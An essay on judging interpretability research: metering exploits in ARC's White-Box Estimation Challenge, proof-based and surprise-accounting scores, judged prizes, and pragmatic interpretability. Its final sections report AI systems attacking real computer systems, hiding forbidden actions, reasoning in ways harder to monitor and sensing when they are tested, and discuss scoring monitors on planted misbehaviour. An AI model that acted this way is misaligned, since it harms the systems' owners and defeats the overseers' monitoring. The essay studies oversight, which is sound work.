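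Each program had 0.4 seconds of residual time per network for loops and bookkeeping. If it exceeded this limit, the grader replaced its answer for that network with zeros. The rules also prohibited substantial arithmetic during residual time, although cheating would have brought little benefit. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per second, one core could do 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs in 0.4 seconds, which is under 4% of the Phase 2 budget.

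As amalgonim had warned during Phase 1, a time limit puts programs that make many small calls to flopscope at a disadvantage. Each call adds a little residual time, so these programs use more of the allowance than ones that do the same arithmetic in a few large calls. On amalgonim's computer, splitting 32 large matrix multiplications into 512 smaller ones added about 0.3 seconds. The grading servers seem to have been faster, since amalgonim's entry used less than a twentieth of the later limit on them. AIcrowd also accepted requests for exceptions.

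Automated checks examined every Phase 2 entry. Flagged entries could go to a review assisted by AI agents, and people handled any unresolved cases. An entry could appear on the leaderboard while still under review, so the public ranking was provisional. AIcrowd also cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10, which slowed anyone tuning a program against the public scores.

| Practice | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
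|---|---|---|
| Altering the meter or its stored counts | Banned | Banned |
| Using an operation with too low a price | Finding it was no offence, but AIcrowd could correct the price and regrade | Contestants had to report the error instead of exploiting it |
| Running compiled code outside flopscope | Allowed for a time charge, but ARC could disqualify deliberate circumvention | Banned |
| Fitting the public networks | Allowed, but no help in the private re-evaluation | No help in the private re-evaluation |

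### Later billing errors

The new rules stopped contestants from bypassing the meter, but they could not guarantee that it assigned the right amount of compute to every operation. By version 0.10.0, the meter had 472 compute values for operations and 18 rates for number formats, according to thylinao's count. The compute value of an operation also depends on the shape of the arrays, as williawa's bug had shown, so the organisers could not check every case by reading the list.

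In August the contestant qi_zhang5 audited the main operations, found none that the meter undercounted, and concluded that the leaders were not using "metering tricks". But mliston had already disclosed a bug in an unusual form of tensordot, a general routine for multiplying arrays. The meter counted the multiplications but not the additions, so a contestant could use roughly twice as many samples within the compute limit. jamesrahenry explains that the audit had covered ordinary uses of tensordot, which the bug did not affect.

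mliston's best public score, 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, came from an entry that used this bug. mliston declared the entry invalid and did not select it for the private re-evaluation. The entry that mliston wrote up instead scored 1.33 × 10⁻⁷.

The two entries that AIcrowd removed from the top of the leaderboard remain harder to explain. Their scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were far better than any published method could account for. After the final public rescore, one of the contestants behind them reappeared with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. jamesrahenry concluded that the rescore had removed the entries without revealing how they worked.

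More reports followed in Phase 2. A contestant asked AIcrowd whether the final evaluation would include fixes for the compute-metering problems listed as issues 264 to 278 on flopscope's GitHub page. In marius_binner's thread, AIcrowd replied that it would address some of the disclosures, release a new version and regrade the affected entries before letting teams choose their final ones. This order is fairer than asking teams to choose first, because the corrections may change which of a team's entries scores best.

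### The cost of policing the meter

AIcrowd originally planned to close Phase 1 on 31 July and Phase 2 on 19 September, and to announce the winners on 1 October. Phase 1 instead closed on 10 August and Phase 2 on 17 October, and AIcrowd moved the announcement to 15 November. Some of this delay may have had other causes, but AIcrowd did a lot of extra work on the meter. It repeatedly regraded entries, redesigned the grading servers and committed ARC to examining prize contenders' code by hand.

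Contestants also lost time because they had to adapt to changes in how the meter counted compute during Phase 1 and rewrite any program that relied on outside libraries before Phase 2. One team, thylinao's, abandoned several methods because the evaluation software listed a limit of 30 seconds per prediction, then found that a graded entry had taken 64.8 seconds on one network without penalty.

AIcrowd made exploits easier to deal with by treating contestants as allies. It offered awards of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, including feedback on the meter, and published enough data on each entry for outsiders to spot suspicious ones. It learned of several of the most serious errors from contestants, some of whom had already exploited them.

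The organisers had also held a three-week warm-up round, during which ARC hoped to smooth out the meter's "rough edges". But AIcrowd introduced a new version of flopscope, with different compute values for its operations, at the start of Phase 1, so the warm-up could not test the meter used for the first cash prizes. Organisers of a similar contest could freeze these values before the warm-up and pay people to try to exploit them. They could also offer far fewer operations, which would give contestants less freedom in designing algorithms but might let the organisers check every value before any prize depended on it.

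## Alternatives to ranking by a single score

In ARC's contest, a small error in the compute meter could reorder the whole leaderboard. Researchers can also judge an explanation of a neural network by turning it into a mathematical proof and measuring how much it proves, or by asking experts to read it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The first method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. By examining the weights, the team found that the models use a simple procedure. The head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number one below it, and copies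 whatever it attends to into the output.

Running a network on every possible sequence can prove that it accurately finds the largest number in each. This takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs and requires no understanding of how the network works. Such understanding makes shorter proofs possible. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, for example, the network has to find 50. Because the attention head outputs a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that if the network can ignore the 12 and the 7 separately, it can also ignore a mixture of them. They had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which took about four million times less computation.

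| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about groups of smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and must use the worst case for anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of the network with the most damaging values possible. The choice of replacement changed the scores a great deal in the contest on language-model circuits, but in these proofs the analyst cannot choose a favourable one.

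Each explanation gets two scores, the accuracy it guarantees and the length of the proof in FLOPs, and these don't always rank one explanation above another. A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy with 2²⁵ FLOPs is neither better nor worse than one that guarantees 70.2% with 2²¹. Contest organisers could limit computation and rank entries by the accuracy they guarantee within that limit, but this would still reward mathematical technique as well as insight. For example, the cruder proof in the last row may assume different values for the same number when it bounds different parts of the network, and avoiding this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

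### False explanations and rival explanations

An entrant with a false explanation cannot use it to prove a false guarantee. The researchers first prove a general theorem, that for every network of the given design, the checking program returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The program uses the explanation only as a suggestion for how to simplify the calculation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe a program that works in four steps:

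1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it finds a margin m by which the idealised network is sure to prefer the right answer.
3. It calculates a limit d on how much the real network could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the input as correct only if m is greater than d.

If m is 5 logits and d is 3, the real network's margin for the right answer must be at least 2 logits. A wrong explanation will usually produce an idealised network far from the real one, so d will be large and the program will prove little. An entrant who writes "this network is 100% accurate" gains nothing, because the program accepts no claim without checking it.

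A high guarantee does not show that every part of the explanation is right. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee with no explanation, so the proof also has to be short.

Wu and colleagues used the method to compare rival accounts of how trained networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Chughtai and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead respond to certain families of rearrangements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed an account that explains both observations and tested it on 100 networks. Their proof took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them.

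The new account also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. When the team inspected these, it found that many did depart from the explanation. Causal tests had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be working as the coset account describes, the results still appeared to support that account.

A low guarantee is much weaker evidence than a high one, though. All 100 networks do have the coset pattern, but it leaves so much unexplained that a proof based on it, which must assume the worst about the rest, can guarantee little. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proof for the rival account, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. In a contest, each team would have to write its own proof.

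### Why the proofs have stayed with small networks

The first networks had no multilayer perceptrons, which are harder to simplify than attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that has one. It adds numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers knew what the perceptron layer computed, because they had tried every input, but they did not know how. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron supplies the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral:

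∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency that the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The team could therefore limit the layer's error by measuring how well the rectangles fit the curve, without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

Larger networks are difficult mainly because worst-case errors build up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying three matrices separately. Each simplification was nearly accurate, but the worst way of combining the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. In a deep network, suppose each layer adds an error of at most δ and can magnify the errors before it by a factor of K. The limit after layer l is then

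ε_l = K ε_(l−1) + δ.

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.07 after three layers and about 43 million after 32. Real errors partly cancel, but a proof has to include a reason why they must cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason.

Researchers also have to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The same procedure would work for any network that has a crosscoder. On a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave a meaningful guarantee for a single perceptron layer but not for the whole model. The proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron, and that feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at the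 neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per neuron raised this share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by about 20%.

A more basic obstacle is that a proof of accuracy requires an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a good reply to a question.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) avoid this obstacle by proving something more modest about real language models. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder's output can stray from the activity it should reproduce when words are replaced with synonyms. For each sentence, their program proves that no coordinate is wrong by more than some δ across a whole region of possible activity. When they retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders with this test in mind, the proven δ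 fell by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since changing one word to a synonym altered GPT-2's own prediction 21% of the time. The program handles one layer at a time and cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff also point out that someone could game a score for stability alone with an autoencoder that activates the same features for every input. It would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Any leaderboard for stable features would therefore have to measure accuracy too.

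### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, already works this way. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC treats an explanation of such a network as a way to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights. One of ARC's tests for a full explanation is surprise accounting.

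Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The total is

surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains after it.

The first term counts the facts about the weights that the analyst had to check and that could have turned out differently. The second measures how unlikely the network's accuracy still looks given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the sum of the two terms is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking one network out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits.

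ARC's smallest example is a network with 10 weights and two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC used its analysis to build a tidier version by hand that is always right. In that version, one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ and the other x₀ − x₁, each only if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Given 3 and 5, they hold 2 and 0, and the network chooses the first position. The trained network does much the same with messier weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

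The gap between its two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. The coefficients change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, one input is always larger than the other, so the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two regions contain the line where the inputs are equal, so there the coefficients have to match closely. ARC's accounts look like this:

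| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The mismatch in the last two regions implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits as well, since it probably had to make those coefficients match.

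The word "plausibly" would be a problem in a contest because nobody has measured how many bits training used. The only firm limit ARC gives is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32 bits. Organisers would also need rules about what counts as a check, and contestants who argued over how much computation a matrix multiplication should count as would probably dispute these rules too.

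The method soon becomes difficult even for ARC. It believes it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of that network's 16 hidden neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and ARC used this idea to build by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that is competitive with running it on random inputs. GPT-2 small has more than 250,000 times as many weights as the 432-weight network.

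ARC has turned this failure into an open challenge with an objective score. A method must be as accurate as random sampling on the 432-weight network, using the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions.

### Prizes decided by judges

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge also included prizes with no scoring formula. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that, in ARC's opinion, most improves understanding of how to estimate a network's output from its weights. ARC is most interested in mechanistic ideas. It is less interested in methods that succeed through heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or careful code optimisation, although it would consider a sampling method based on an interesting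 observation about the networks' structure.

Entrants can greatly improve their chances by explaining how their method works and how they developed it. Each write-up must refer to one entry that the grader has successfully run, so nobody can win with an untested idea. AIcrowd welcomes negative results. Entrants get an extra week after each phase to finish writing.

ARC encourages contestants to use language models because it cares about the quality of an idea, not its origin. It does not want code that nobody can decipher, and contestants must disclose how much of the code and write-up a language model produced. If they aren't sure why their program works, they must label the explanation as guesswork, for example by saying that a language model suggested it and they did not check it. An unlabelled dubious claim makes ARC more sceptical of the rest of the write-up, and it may stop reading.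 The labelling rule seems good, since it can take an expert an afternoon to refute a convincing explanation that a language model wrote in a minute.

ARC expected to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first, then reward the one whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. Reading in order of score saves time, but it brings back some of the leaderboard's faults. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry in Phase 1 advanced the kind of method ARC wants but scored worse than random sampling, so a judge using this order would reach it late, if at all.

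Martian, a company that works on interpretability, offers a larger prize of $1 million for a much broader range of research. It plans to judge papers by how much progress they could make on four problems: making methods generalise beyond the cases used to develop them, help people with real tasks, give complete explanations, and work on the largest models. Martian focuses on models that write code, because researchers can run a program, inspect each step and test whether the result is correct.

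The four aims can conflict, since a complete account of a small network may be useless to an engineer and a useful tool may explain very little. Martian's announcement does not rank the aims, so two reasonable judges could choose different winners. Casper has already praised two conflicting explanations of the same network, which is a milder case of this problem. A worse danger is that judges may favour their own school of thought, as reviewers in computational linguistics did.

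Judging is also slow. If 50 teams submit write-ups and each takes three hours to read properly, one judge needs nearly four working weeks. Adding a second judge to check how consistent the first one is doubles the hours. Organisers can do this once or twice a year, but not for the thousands of small trials that drove progress in speech recognition. Judges are best suited to choosing among a few finished projects, especially if they publish their reasons so that other researchers can disagree with them.

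### Should interpretability researchers compete on scores?

In his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Casper criticised interpretability researchers for relying on intuition to judge explanations. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues built MIB because nobody could tell whether a new method was an improvement without a common test. Martian adds that comparing interpretability methods only with one another amounts to "grading on a curve", and wants researchers to compare them with simple alternatives such as changing the prompt. It cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because the autoencoders did worse than a simple probe on a classification task relevant to safety.

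Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that careful observation can be rigorous evidence when it reveals structure that is very unlikely to be an accident of the measurement. A score covers only what its designer thought to measure, so researchers who look only at scores will miss whatever they did not expect.

For example, Wu and colleagues plotted vectors extracted from the weights of one of the networks that combine rearrangements, and the points formed an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces. The pattern is clearly not noise, even without a benchmark to confirm it, and no benchmark would have led the team to look for it. The team's later proofs depended on this discovery. A leaderboard would also have given ARC no credit for what it learned about five neurons in its 432-weight network, because that knowledge was not yet enough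 to produce a competitive estimate.

People who favour scores can cite the same networks in reply. Two earlier teams had studied them carefully, found real patterns, and published different accounts of the algorithm. Further observation might eventually have resolved the disagreement, but the proofs provided a quick and fairly objective measure of how much each account left out. Observation seems indispensable for finding an explanation but much less reliable for judging whether it is complete.

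Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a position between the two. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with experiments. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are testable problems on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. The researchers weakened the model's internal signs of suspecting a test and checked whether it behaved worse, and they learned something useful about the model without a complete explanation of any circuit.

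A proxy task is less likely to be gamed than a leaderboard because the researchers who choose it want to know the answer. They can drop the task when it stops being informative, whereas contestants have to keep optimising their score until the deadline. This protection depends on researchers being honest with themselves, and it weakens if a task becomes so popular that reviewers expect record results on it.

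The strongest objection to the pragmatic approach is that it favours methods that already work. A proxy task on a current model will usually reward a simple probe over an attempt at full understanding that might take ten years. ARC, which released AlgZoo partly in response to this debate, argues that even ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Supporters of the pragmatic approach, such as Nanda, could reply that ARC's difficulty in understanding a model with 432 weights is a good reason not to wait for full understanding. The disagreement is now prominent enough that *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) plans the programme of a 2026 conference workshop around it.

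### What Anthropic now wants to measure

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the best-known work on reverse-engineering neural networks, has also become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still plans to do basic science on how models think and how training shapes them.

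One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. After several incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, it also wants to find out why models misbehave.

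Organisers could score monitors fairly easily by planting misbehaviour and counting how much each monitor catches, but they would have to choose the measure carefully. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves hidden misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be real. A leaderboard that reported only the 90% catch rate would make this monitor look ready for use.

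Anthropic has already tested one such tool this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a good training score would have been poor evidence of good explanations. The team therefore gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

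Investigations of real incidents are harder to score, because nobody planted the cause and there may be only one case. Investigators can still make a testable prediction. If they think a particular line in the instructions led a model to attack a real computer system, they can remove it, run the model many times in a sealed copy of the same situation, and count how often it attacks.
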